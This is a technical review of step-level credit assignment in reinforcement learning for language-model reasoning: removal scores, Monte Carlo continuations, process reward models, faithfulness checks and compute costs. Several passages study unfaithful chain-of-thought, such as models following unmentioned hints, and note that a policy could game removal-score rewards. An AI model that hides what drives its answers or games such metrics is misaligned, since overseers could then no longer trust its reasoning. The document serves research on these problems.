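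Intervention training gives the model a reference solution to compare with its failed attempt. The model finds the first error and writes one replacement step. Continuing from that step raised the success rate to 1.56 percent and solved 80 of the 334 problems at least once, compared with 31 for a plain restart. Replacement steps written without the reference solution gave a success rate of only 0.17 percent.

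The model first learns to imitate the correct opening followed by the replacement step, using only replacements that led to at least one correct solution. This teaches the policy a specific alternative, which a negative advantage does not do. Yang and colleagues leave out the rest of the successful solution because imitating it made the model solve far fewer problems, possibly by narrowing what it explored later. The second stage is ordinary GRPO with uniform credit.

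The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, compares the final model, at 25.6 percent, with the untrained model, at 11.7 percent. Reinforcement learning without the replacement steps reached 23.5 percent, so the replacement steps added about 2 points, on a test of 40 problems. The paper's overall average rises from 28.3 with plain reinforcement learning to 33.7 with the replacement steps, but this average includes the reward on the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the average rises from 32.0 to 34.9.

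Plain reinforcement learning also had no access to the reference solutions. A fairer comparison is with a method that gives the model part of the reference solution as a hint. That method averaged 29.9 on the same four tests. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their method with a process reward model, because no good one existed for their Qwen3 models and training one would have been expensive.

### The case for uniform credit

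Uniform credit is still the usual choice. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training methods for language models work from the complete outcome because rewards are sparse. Uniform credit needs no span detector, judge or reference solution, and a policy can't raise its reward by dividing its steps differently. Its errors are mostly noise that averages out, whereas weights that depend on later text can introduce errors that more data won't remove.

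The experiments also suggest that training tolerates this noise fairly well. Random weights made little difference to accuracy in most of Khandoga and colleagues' runs and in Li and colleagues' tests. Good weights usually added one to three points. Bad weights could ruin a run; the simple rule Fan and colleagues tried on household tasks, for instance, did worse than plain GRPO.

The argument is weaker for agents that act over many turns and for problems where every attempt fails. In the second case, all the advantages are zero, so multiplying them by weights changes nothing. Resets, replacement steps, and step scores added to the advantage rather than multiplied by it can still produce a useful signal.

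### What a fair comparison holds equal

A gain over GRPO shows that better credit helps only if the methods differ in little else. The size of the update is easy to overlook. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, weight tokens purely by position, without measuring what any of them contributed, and report an average gain of more than 3 points over GRPO. One version multiplies the loss of token t, counting from zero, by

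1 + λ + λ² + … + λᵗ

With λ = 0.99, this weight rises from 1 at the first token to 64 after 100 tokens, then keeps rising towards 100. Another version applies the same sum to log-probabilities, which gives the earliest tokens the largest weights before clipping. The paper reports gains from both versions.

Opposite patterns can't both show where credit belongs. But in a long solution, both versions give most tokens a weight close to 100, so they may help partly by changing the scale of the update or how often clipping applies. So any weighting based on step scores should have to outperform one based only on position with the same average. The same test should apply to scores from other sources, such as *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026), which gives more weight to tokens that carry more of the model's attention towards the answer.

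The baseline also needs as much tuning as the new method. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which assigns credit to segments of tool use, trained its GRPO and PPO baselines on the same data with the same search system and tuned their settings carefully. It left out methods that learn from GPT-4's judgments because they have more information and so aren't directly comparable. By that standard, intervention training should be compared with other methods that see reference solutions.

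Which method performs best can depend on how long training runs. Fan and colleagues' rule helped at iteration 10 but was far behind by iteration 60, and removal weights on programming problems also started ahead and then fell back. A comparison should fix the final training step in advance and show results throughout training. It should also count the computation used for scoring, since GRPO could use the same amount to sample more solutions.

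Detecting gains this small takes several seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.5 points, a 0.9-point gain is 2.2 standard errors with three seeds per method and 2.8 with five. Separate papers rarely match on all these conditions, and Zhang deliberately doesn't rank their results in the survey.

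## Checking whether a score reflects what the step did

Higher accuracy after training is weak evidence that the step scores were right, since weights based only on a token's position can also raise accuracy. Controls that invert the weights are a better test, but they check the scores only on average. Checking individual scores requires further experiments on the solutions.

### Two meanings of faithfulness

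A credit score is faithful if it matches a step's effect under a stated intervention, such as deleting the step or having the policy write something else there. Chain-of-thought faithfulness refers to whether the written reasoning produces the model's answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes it as a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer. In its example of a failure, the model changes its answer to match a misleading hint in the prompt, but the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

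Removal scores have little to measure if the reasoning doesn't produce the answer. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 with no reasoning and 0.98 with all of it. Removing one step usually lowers this probability less than removing every step, so no step should score much above log(0.98 / 0.95), or about 0.03. A step can score higher if the remaining text is misleading or if the gap itself disrupts the model's prediction. A process reward model may still give every step 0.97, which would be correct if every step is valid.

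Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, report figures that show the difference between tasks. They replaced one step at a time with an irrelevant fact from the same subject area, kept the rest of the text, and measured the fall in the answer's log-probability. They also measured the fall after removing a step and everything that followed it. These are the averages for two baseline models, which they had fine-tuned on final answers only:

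| Model and dataset | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Fall, one step replaced | Fall, step and all later text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 8% | 50% | 1.10 | 3.95 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 72% | 77% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 90% | 0.43 | 3.47 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 40% | 87% | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Mistral-7B hardly needed its reasoning on StrategyQA, and its step scores there are close to zero, at 0.03. StrategyQA has true-or-false questions, so even a model that went from certainty to guessing would show a fall of only 0.69, but 0.03 is far below that. Qwen3-8B got 40 percent of answers right without reasoning, which is worse than guessing. This may come from a problem with the format of its answers, so it isn't good evidence that the model needed to reason.

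A high removal score doesn't show that the written reasoning is complete either, because removing steps can't reveal an influence that never appeared in the text. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2025 finding that reasoning models that used a hint mentioned it in only 1 to 20 percent of cases.

### Comparing the score with a stronger intervention

The most direct check is to intervene more realistically on a sample of steps and see whether the low-compute score ranks them in a similar order. Li and colleagues did this for OAR's token scores. They replaced a token in a correct solution with the model's second most likely token at that point, then had the model write the rest, always choosing the most likely next token. If the final answer became wrong, they labelled the original token a "causal pivot".

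They applied this test to 500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B. For each scoring method, they ranked the tokens and counted the pivots among the top-scoring ones. A random ranking would find about 10 percent of the pivots in the top 10 percent of tokens. OAR-P found the most pivots at every cut-off, followed by OAR-G, and both did substantially better than ranking by entropy. Masking a token and replacing it with a plausible alternative therefore often identify the same tokens, even though OAR keeps the later text fixed and the substitution test rewrites it.

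The substitution test is an imperfect reference, however, because it gives a scoring method credit for finding places where a forced error would do damage, even if the policy rarely makes that error. Suppose the policy writes the "7" of 72 with probability 0.99, and the next most likely token is "6". Forcing the "6" may well ruin the answer, so the test labels the "7" a pivot. But a token with probability 0.99 has an advantage of at most 0.01. Entropy weighting gives such tokens low scores by design, which probably explains part of its poor result.

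The test also uses only one alternative and one continuation. If the alternative is a synonym, a crucial token can appear unimportant. Because all 500 original solutions were correct, no substitution could turn a wrong answer into a right one, so the test can't identify tokens that made a correct answer less likely or check scores in failed solutions.

Reference values estimated by sampling also need to be checked. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied teams of language-model agents that pass messages to one another. At each of 100 held-out points in a two-agent team, they estimated reference values for four alternative messages, using 16 fresh continuations per message. Estimates from a separate set of four continuations had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with these values, while a trained critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.29. Estimates from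 a second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of only 0.73 with the reference values.

The score's correlation of 0.69 with the reference would look mediocre without the correlation of 0.73 between the two references for comparison. A perfect score could exceed 0.73, because only the reference would contain noise. It would reach about √0.73, or 0.85, if the errors in the two references are independent. The same design would work for reasoning steps, although Chen and colleagues tested only whole messages.

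### Looking for damage from unnatural text

A step can score highly because the answer depends on its content, or because removing it leaves a gap that disrupts the model's output. The padding in Khandoga and colleagues' procedure may have the second effect. Researchers can separate the two by scoring the same steps with padding, with deletion and with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and by including some steps that clearly carry no information.

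Suppose this gives the following falls in log-probability for two steps of the egg problem:

| Step | Padding | Deletion | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement of the problem | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2. 6 × 4 = 24 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.02 |

The restatement adds nothing to the problem, so its score of 0.60 must come from the padding. Damage from the padding probably also accounts for most of step 2's 0.90, leaving about 0.30, which is close to the result for deletion. The paraphrase changes only the wording of the calculation, so its low score suggests that the answer doesn't depend on the exact wording.

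This check works only if the paraphrase preserves the step's meaning. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses "paraphrasing" for a test that may invert or distort that meaning. A large effect in such a test would show that the model follows the altered content, not that rewording causes damage.

Chen and colleagues analyse the problem mathematically for agents. Suppose a method values an agent's message by replacing it with an empty one. If the agent would write an empty message only once in a thousand runs, the agents after it now read something they would almost never see. The resulting bias satisfies

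|bias| ≤ TV × (highest value − lowest value)

TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Here it compares what a later agent reads with and without the original message, and it is at least 0.999. The values are the expected rewards after each input the later agent might receive. Sampling more continuations doesn't reduce this bias, because it comes from replacing the message, not from chance.

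The bias is the same for every alternative message at a given point in a solution, so it doesn't affect how they rank. But it differs between points, so it can distort the rankings from step removal, which compares steps at different points. A step may rank too high if removing it leaves an especially strange gap.

The formula only limits the bias, so Chen and colleagues also measured it, at 150 points in a three-agent team solving MATH-500 problems. They found no detectable difference between deleting a message and replacing it with a fixed placeholder (p = 0.92). Both methods could still introduce bias, because they leave the later agents without a message they would normally receive.

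At the 52 points where the later answer depended heavily on the message and the alternatives differed strongly in estimated value, the average bias was only +0.02. The average absolute bias was 0.20, but some of that is sampling error, since an average over 16 continuations has a standard error of 0.125 when the success rate is 0.5. The measurements therefore don't establish a large bias on average, but errors at individual points could still be substantial.

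Text can also be fluent but unlike anything the model would have written at that point, as *Thought Branches* showed with handwritten insertions. A replacement sampled from the policy itself is the least artificial, but sampling gives up the fixed text that lets step removal use little compute.

### Removing steps together

Single removals miss results that appear more than once, such as the 72 in steps 4 and 5 of the egg solution. Shapley values would account for every combination of steps, but a few joint removals are enough to reveal most simple repetition:

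1. Remove each step separately.
2. Remove every line that states the answer, all at once.
3. Remove each step together with everything after it.
4. Remove all the reasoning.

Swaroop and colleagues' figures contain a rough version of this comparison. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, replacing one step lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.43 on average, while removing a step and everything after it lowered it by 3.47, about eight times as much. Some of that difference is expected because the second method removes more text, always including the last line. But the comparison shows that low scores for single steps don't mean the whole text is unnecessary.

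On StrategyQA, the same model's scores were 0.07 and 0.15. Removing many steps together had little more effect than replacing one, so repetition can't be the main reason for the low scores. The model could apparently assign about the same probability to its answer with much less text.

Joint removal leaves larger gaps than single removal, so it is more likely to produce unnatural input. A useful control is to remove the same number of uninformative lines from similar positions. If that causes nearly as large a fall, the joint score isn't good evidence of redundancy.

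### Repeating the measurement

Running the same calculation twice can give different scores even with the same random seeds. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. That order can change with the number of requests the software processes together. A small rounding difference can then change which token the model writes, which can change the rest of the continuation.

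As a model writes a solution, it stores intermediate results for each token in its key-value (KV) cache. Feeding a partial solution back into the model recalculates those results in larger blocks, so they don't exactly match the originals. VinePPO and similar methods assume that the mismatch doesn't matter.

In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) tested on GSM8K whether re-feeding the text gives the same credit scores as resuming from the stored cache. Matteson scored tokens for which the model had a close second choice. Each token's credit was the success rate of K continuations after the original token minus the rate for K continuations after the second choice. Matteson computed every score three times with the same seeds. The first two runs resumed from the stored cache, so any disagreement between them is the noise floor. The third run cleared the cache and re-fed the text.

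In the main configuration, with K = 4, 636 scores were nonzero in at least one run. Of these, 15.1 percent changed between positive, zero and negative from one identical run to the other, and 33.8 percent did so between the first run and the re-fed run. Across six configurations and three models, 9 to 23 percent of such scores changed between identical runs, and re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points. Among scores that were nonzero in the first run, re-feeding added 7 to 21 points.

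Most of these changes were to or from zero. Re-feeding turned a positive score negative, or the reverse, in 0.5 to 6.2 percent of cases. The average shift in the main configuration was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so averages over many tokens are largely unaffected.

Choosing individual tokens is less reliable. Matteson selected "critical" tokens with scores of at least 0.5 in either direction. In the main configuration, only 68 percent of the tokens selected by either the first run or the re-fed run were selected by both. For the two identical runs, the overlap was 84 percent. With K = 16, these figures rose to 90 and 96 percent, because finer estimates are less likely to cross the threshold between runs.

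Batch-invariant kernels removed the problem. These low-level routines add numbers in the same order however the software groups the requests. In a test with 395 tokens from ten problems, all three runs gave identical scores. Matteson recommends resuming from the stored cache when these routines aren't available, and reporting the noise floor whether or not they are.

Scores can be identical across runs and still be inaccurate. All of Matteson's runs reused the same seeds, and batch-invariant kernels only ensure that the same seed leads to the same continuation. New seeds would still give different estimates, with a standard error of about 0.35 for K = 4 when both success rates are near 0.5. A repeatability check should therefore rescore a sample of steps twice, once with the same seeds to detect numerical noise and once with new seeds to detect sampling noise.

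The noise matters particularly for tests that use a single greedy continuation, such as Li and colleagues' substitution test. In the most similar of Matteson's configurations, identical runs disagreed on 13.8 percent of the nonzero scores, and re-feeding produced disagreement on 40.2 percent. Removal scores should be more stable, because they use the probability of a fixed answer and involve no sampling, but Matteson didn't measure them. All the tests used one kind of GPU and one version of the software. Tokens without a close second choice may be less sensitive to the noise.

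Repeatability also depends on how much the alternatives differ in value. Chen and colleagues split the continuations for each message into two halves, ranked the alternatives using each half, and compared the rankings. For the first message, the correlation between rankings was 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, where the first agent only restates the problem. Sampling noise was roughly twice as high in the longer chain, but the real differences in value between the alternatives had almost disappeared.

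### Experiments on whether the reasoning produces the answer

The standard tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness date from 2023. *CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three from Lanham and colleagues (2023): cutting the reasoning short and asking for an answer, inserting a mistake, and replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length. Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models could follow a bias in the prompt while writing reasoning that appeared independent of it.

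Later studies apply these tests to more models and to single steps. Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 models by removing each sentence in turn and by giving the model each sentence alone. These are some of their results, as percentages of sentences:

| Model | GSM8K: removal changes the answer | GSM8K: one sentence is enough | Sentiment: removal changes the answer | Sentiment: one sentence is enough |
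|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 4.8 | 88.7 | 14.8 | 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6 | 93.4 | 10.8 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 92.5 | 6.7 | 35.6 | 40.0 |
| o4-mini | 87.5 | 1.7 | 88.3 | 1.6 |

They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes models depend on their individual steps, since DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were trained this way. However, the o4-mini figures for sentiment are hard to accept. The task has two answers, positive and negative, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time. Given one sentence, o4-mini matched it only 1.6 percent of the time. Unless it almost always switched to the opposite answer, many of its responses probably contained no usable answer. The same failure could explain why removing a sentence seemed to matter so often.

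A simple control is to feed the intact reasoning back to the model and count how often it repeats its answer. If the answer often changes, the removal results can't show which steps the model needed. OpenAI hides o4-mini's full reasoning from users, so the test could cover only that model's visible steps.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested four models on artificial tasks, which are useful for checking a removal method because the experimenter controls which information matters. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3 percent of the time for reviews with one clear cue and 35 percent of the time for reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 8 and 28 percent. The method can therefore detect dependence on single sentences in models that show little of it on ordinary tasks.

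Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary lengthened its average solution from 12.3 to 17.6 steps but raised the share of necessary steps only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent.

A step's influence on the answer can also depend on its position. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a step, cuts off everything after it, and measures the effect on the answer. It repeats this at up to five positions in correct solutions to look for a "reasoning horizon" where a step's influence peaks. Basu and Chakraborty report that the horizon lies 70 to 85 percent of the way through the reasoning and that later steps have almost no influence, so the final lines of a solution may be a poor place to judge whether a model uses its reasoning.

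A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measures how far answers depend on steps that, given the meaning of the text, shouldn't support them. This kind of unfaithfulness had no consistent relationship with whether the answer was correct, but it rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer in every model and dataset tested, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. An outcome reward therefore does little to encourage faithful reasoning directly, and it may be useful to check uncertain answers first for unfaithful reasoning.

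### Training answers to depend on the text

If a removal score becomes part of the reward, a policy can raise the score without reasoning differently. In the egg problem, step 4 has a removal score of only 0.02 because step 5 repeats the total. If the model stopped writing step 5, the score would rise to 0.67 and step 4 would look indispensable, even though the model found the answer in the same way. A policy could also raise removal scores by leaving out useful checks or by getting worse at answering without the removed text.

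Yu and colleagues found evidence of such side effects. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. Besides the reward for correct answers, some versions received an extra reward if cutting the reasoning short changed the answer ("early answering") or lowered its probability (a measure called CIR). Their own method, CRoS, rewards solutions whose answer becomes less likely when the steps are in a different order. These are the accuracies at the default difficulty:

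| Training reward | Puzzles used in training | New puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0% | 37.0% |
| Correct answers only | 34.5% | 41.8% |
| + early answering | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| + CIR | 32.5% | 34.2% |
| + effect of inserted mistakes | 34.5% | 43.0% |
| + effect of reordering (CRoS) | 34.5% | 46.8% |

Training with either of the two rewards based on cutting the text short made the model less accurate on new puzzles. Yu and colleagues report that existing rewards of this kind made reasoning less informative and reduced exploration and self-correction. They argue that removing text or inserting errors changes the information in the text, whereas reordering the steps keeps each one intact.

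CRoS computes its score with a frozen copy of the starting model, so the reward measures how much that copy depends on the order of the steps. The policy could learn to write steps whose order matters more to the copy without relying more on those steps itself. A separate test with hints gives better evidence about the trained policy. When a hint changed the answer, the model trained with CRoS acknowledged the hint 34.0 percent of the time, compared with 20.2 percent for the best alternative. This is an improvement, but the model still left most of these hints unmentioned.

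LIFT uses fine-tuning instead of a reward. Swaroop and colleagues replaced a step with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and kept continuations in which the original answer had become clearly less likely. They then trained the model on the text after the replacement, adding the correct answer to the higher-scoring examples. On GSM8K, they measured how much the log-probability fell when they replaced a step but kept the later text. After this training, it fell by 1.63 for Mistral-7B, compared with 1.10 for the baseline model, and by 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.43.

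The training examples all involved replaced steps, so a larger effect from replacing steps might only show that the models had learned to react to irrelevant facts. Cutting the solution short is a more independent test, and it also had a larger effect on the LIFT models than on the baseline models (5.32 against 3.95 for Mistral-7B and 4.66 against 3.47 for Qwen3-8B). This is some evidence that the LIFT models came to depend more on the text. But Swaroop and colleagues measured accuracy without reasoning only for the baseline models, so the LIFT models may score higher partly because they were worse at answering directly.

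LIFT reportedly caused no significant loss of accuracy, but Mistral-7B scored 41 percent on GSM8K with it, compared with 50 percent for the baseline. With 480 problems, that difference is nearly three standard errors, even if the two sets of results are treated as independent. On StrategyQA, Mistral-7B scored 84 percent with LIFT, compared with 77 percent for the baseline. The two versions of Qwen3-4B had nearly the same accuracy on all three datasets.

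Basu and Chakraborty rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model directly when removing a step changed its answer. The average reward was −0.14, compared with −0.34 for training on correctness alone, but the methods reward different things, so these averages may not be comparable. In a version with an added constraint, they also tracked the KL divergence between the answer distributions with and without a step. It stayed at 0.0000035, so removing a step still barely changed the distribution. The constraint was meant to keep the divergence above −0.05, but a KL divergence can't be negative, so the constraint could have no effect.

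Using removal scores as weights gives a model less incentive to game them, because the outcome still determines the reward. Khandoga and colleagues and Li and colleagues report accuracy gains, but these don't show whether the trained models depended more on their reasoning. Finding out would require testing the models before and after training, both without reasoning and with an intervention that wasn't used in training. The baseline needs the same tests, because ordinary outcome training may also change how much a model depends on its reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty cite a 2026 result by Han and colleagues in which ordinary outcome training reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy, although they themselves conclude that reinforcement learning makes reasoning more faithful.

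### Matching the claim to the evidence

Zhang divides the evidence for a credit score into four tiers:

| Tier | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restored-interventional | Return to the same state, change the action, and run both versions | Continuations with and without a step, from the same saved state |
| Observational-causal | Recorded data, plus assumptions that make the comparison fair | Comparing past solutions that did and didn't include a step |
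| Model-relative counterfactual | A model's prediction of what another action would cause | A simulated tool response |
| Predictive or proxy | A score that goes along with success or correctness | A critic, a judge or a process reward model |

Without those assumptions, even unlimited recorded data may not show whether a step helps or harms on average. Suppose an agent uses a tool whenever a hidden setting is on, never uses it when the setting is off, and always succeeds. The tool may be essential when the setting is on, or it may be unnecessary then and cause a failure if used when the setting is off. Both possibilities would produce the same records, so the data couldn't show which is true.

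Zhang also proposes a reporting card, the CA-ID Card, with six entries. Here it is for Khandoga and colleagues' removal score and for a process reward model trained on continuations, as in Math-Shepherd:

| Entry | Removal score | Process reward model score |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and quantity | A span; the fall in log-probability of the solution's own answer when padding replaces it | A step; the predicted label, based on whether enough continuations reached the correct answer |
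| State before the step | The problem and earlier text, fed back into the policy | The problem and earlier text, given to the reward model |
| Source of the comparison | The policy run on the intact and the masked text | A prediction; nothing runs again |
| What follows the step | The original later text, then the answer | Nothing during scoring; a completer's continuations when making the labels |
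| Support and uncertainty | Padding is unfamiliar input; compare other replacements and repeat the runs | Steps may differ from the training data; compare scores with new continuations |
| Use in training | A weight from 0.5 to 4.0 on the solution's advantage | A step reward; state whether training uses the sum or the minimum |

The removal score seems to belong in the top tier as evidence that masking a particular span makes a particular answer less likely, because it comes from running the policy with and without the mask. It is only a proxy for whether the step improved the chance of a correct answer, since the policy doesn't write anything new and the answer being scored may be wrong.

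The process reward model's score is a proxy for either claim until someone compares it with the results of an intervention. For example, a model trained to predict whether any of eight continuations succeeds could give a high score to a step after which the completer usually fails.

On the card, the team also states a result that would prove its claim wrong. For either score, it could choose 100 steps and a minimum acceptable rank correlation between the scores and the steps' advantages before seeing any results, then estimate those advantages by sampling 200 continuations before and after each step. If the correlation fell below the minimum, the team would have to stop describing the score as the step's contribution to success, though the score could still be useful for training.

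## What each method costs and when to use it

Scoring steps takes extra computation, and the amount can differ by a factor of hundreds between methods. You can estimate it roughly using only the length of the solution, the number of steps and the number of continuations.

### Token counts

For a solution of L tokens split into n steps of equal length, step removal runs the policy once on each of the n masked versions. Each version has about L tokens, so the method reads about nL tokens, plus L for the intact text, and generates none. Monte Carlo estimation samples K continuations at each of n points. A continuation is half the length of the solution on average, so the method generates about nKL/2 tokens. A trained process reward model reads the solution's L tokens once.

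Zhang puts the typical number of steps at 3 to 10 for GSM8K and 20 to 100 for hard competition problems. With K = 8, one solution of each kind has these costs:

| Method | Formula | L = 500, n = 10 | L = 20,000, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | L read | 500 | 20,000 |
| Removal, step by step | nL read | 5,000 | 2 million |
| Removal, token by token | L² read | 250,000 | 400 million |
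| Monte Carlo estimation | nKL/2 generated | 20,000 | 8 million |

The second solution is 40 times as long as the first and has ten times as many steps, so scoring it by step removal or by sampling takes 400 times as many tokens. Eight continuations per point are also too few to score individual steps reliably. Using 200 per point would take 500,000 tokens for the short solution and 200 million for the long one.

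Using fewer points reduces computation the most. With ten points instead of 100, the long solution needs 800,000 generated tokens at K = 8. Zhang says VinePPO needs K × L continuations, which would be 160,000 for this solution, but that would be true only if it scored every token. VinePPO scores whole steps, so it would need 800 continuations.

### Why generating costs more than reading

To process any token, a graphics processor (GPU) has to load the model's weights from memory. When the model reads a finished text, all the tokens are already available, so the GPU can process hundreds of them per load. When the model generates text, each token depends on the one before, so the GPU processes only one token per sequence before it has to load the weights again (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026). This leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time. For the model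 Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that generating moves roughly 100 times as much data per arithmetic operation as reading.

The difference in time can be nearly as large. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026), a study of the energy used by thanking chatbots, fits a formula in which each token read takes about 0.0003 seconds and each token generated takes about 0.026 seconds, or about 82 times as long.

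Sampling many continuations at once narrows the gap. *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) reports that the time needed to load the weights barely depends on how many sequences share the load, until the arithmetic units are fully occupied. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes, and an A100 GPU can load about 2 terabytes a second, so one sequence can't grow by more than about 140 tokens a second. Kazemnejad and colleagues report up to 5,000 tokens a second on one A100, which is possible only if dozens of sequences share each load. At that rate, scoring with K = 8 takes 4 seconds for the short solution and 27 minutes for the long one. *SPAD* (2025) likewise finds that arithmetic limits the speed of generation when batches are large, as it usually does for reading.

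*HyPAIC* (2026) describes how reusing the key-value cache reduces later computation. In step removal, the text before the masked step never changes, so the software can reuse the cache for that text and process only the masked step and what follows. This prefix caching roughly halves the number of tokens processed, from 5,000 to 2,750 for the short solution and from 2 million to about 1 million for the long one.

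For Monte Carlo estimation, caching removes almost all the input processing but doesn't reduce generation. With caching, the model processes the long solution's 20,000 tokens once, instead of processing the opening text separately for each of the 800 continuations, which would total about 8 million tokens. It still has to generate 8 million tokens. Resuming from the cache also avoids the mismatch that Matteson found when re-feeding text.

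### Measured overheads

Khandoga and colleagues timed training runs of 500 steps on a single L40S GPU, with and without span removal:

| Model | DAPO | With span removal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 405 minutes | 535 minutes | 32% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 403 minutes | 578 minutes | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 412 minutes | 715 minutes | 74% |

The 32 percent may be too low. The paper also reports 21.5 seconds of scoring per training step for that model, which adds up to 179 minutes, or 44 percent. The same calculation matches the reported totals for the other two models. Memory use didn't increase, because the masked passes don't store anything for computing gradients.

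For Qwen2.5-3B, each training step spent 42.4 seconds generating solutions and 36.4 seconds scoring about six spans in each. Reading a token therefore took roughly a seventh as long as generating one. This is much smaller than the 82-fold difference above, partly because the software generates solutions in batches but doesn't yet batch the masked passes. Khandoga and colleagues expect batching to improve GPU use by a factor of two or three, which would reduce the 74 percent to between 25 and 37 percent. They also estimate that scoring only three spans per solution would cut the number of passes by 40 to 60 percent. If every attempt at a problem fails, its solutions need no scoring because their advantage is already zero.

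They argue that faster learning can make up for the overhead. With removal weights, the three models reached DAPO's final accuracy after 100, 225 and 125 of the 500 steps, in the order of the table. But DAPO may also have reached that accuracy well before step 500 and then levelled off, so a fair comparison would use the first time each method reached it. For Qwen2.5-3B, the extra 303 minutes would have been enough for about 370 more steps of DAPO, and the paper doesn't report a run that long.

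Li and colleagues timed OAR on eight H100 GPUs. Relative to GRPO, the gradient version took 1.4 times as long. Masking each token separately took 4.2 times as long when run in batches, and would take 18.7 times as long when run one token after another. These figures are for model update time per token and exclude the time spent generating solutions. The paper doesn't report what share of a GRPO run is spent on updates. If it were 30 percent, the whole run would take 1.12, 1.96 and 6.3 times as long, respectively.

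Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy 1.51 times as fast with the larger model and 3.0 times as fast with the smaller one. Raising K from 1 to 9 made each iteration slower but shortened the time needed to reach a given accuracy. VinePPO also saves memory because it has no critic, whereas PPO's critic and its optimiser need 112 gigabytes for a 7-billion-parameter model. Guo and colleagues report that SPO-chain spent less time generating than VinePPO.

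These measurements can't be used to rank the methods. The 74 percent is the increase for a whole run compared with DAPO, the 4.2 is the ratio of update time to that of GRPO, and the 3.0 is a time saving compared with PPO, which already trains a critic. The hardware and models also differ. Li and colleagues limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, so neither their figures nor those from GSM8K can be used to predict the overhead at 20,000 tokens. Of the 42 papers Zhang audited, 21 gave a numerical overhead and only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget of their baseline. Zhang found no systematic answer to whether a fixed budget is better used for finer credit or for more solutions, but expects finer credit to become more worthwhile as solutions get longer.

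### What the labels cost

A process reward model takes little computation to run only if it isn't much larger than the policy. Reading 500 tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as reading 24,000 with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which is almost five times as many tokens as step removal reads. A judge that writes a 200-token analysis before judging each step also generates 2,000 tokens for the short solution and 20,000 for the long one.

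Most of the computation for a process reward model goes into labelling its training data. Suppose a team labels 860,000 solutions, as the Qwen team did, and each has 500 tokens and ten steps. With eight continuations per step, labelling takes about 17 billion generated tokens. Sampling continuations directly would take as many tokens for 860,000 solutions, so the process reward model saves computation only if it scores more solutions than that. A run like VinePPO's on GSM8K, with 64 solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems, has fewer than 480,000. Training a process reward model from scratch for one such run would therefore take more computation than sampling. But several runs can share the model, and using a published one requires no labelling.

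A judge can label steps with less computation than continuations require. A 72-billion-parameter judge that writes 500 tokens about each solution uses about a quarter of the computation that a 7-billion-parameter model needs to generate 20,000 tokens of continuations. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reduces computation further by having a strong reasoning model label only the most uncertain of over a million examples. It reports a ProcessBench score of 75.0 with 6 percent of the tokens the Qwen team generated for annotation. Part of that comparison is an estimate, because the Qwen team's filtered training data isn't public.

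Human labels cost the most. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step labels for advanced mathematics, took over 500 hours of human work, including three rounds of review. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is over $25,000 for one test set. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a human label cost 8.3 cents and a label from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. Those prices don't apply to steps in a proof, because the labels were for hate speech in TikTok comments, which people can judge in seconds.

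### Which method fits which task

Step removal suits short solutions with one checkable answer, such as grade-school arithmetic. The answer is only a few tokens long, so its probability is easy to compute, and ten passes over 500 tokens take little enough compute to run throughout training. If the scores will be used for training and there is enough compute to generate 20,000 tokens per solution, continuations are better because they can justify negative credit for harmful steps. Removal is failing if empty phrases score as high as calculations, or if every step scores near zero even though the model can't answer without its reasoning.

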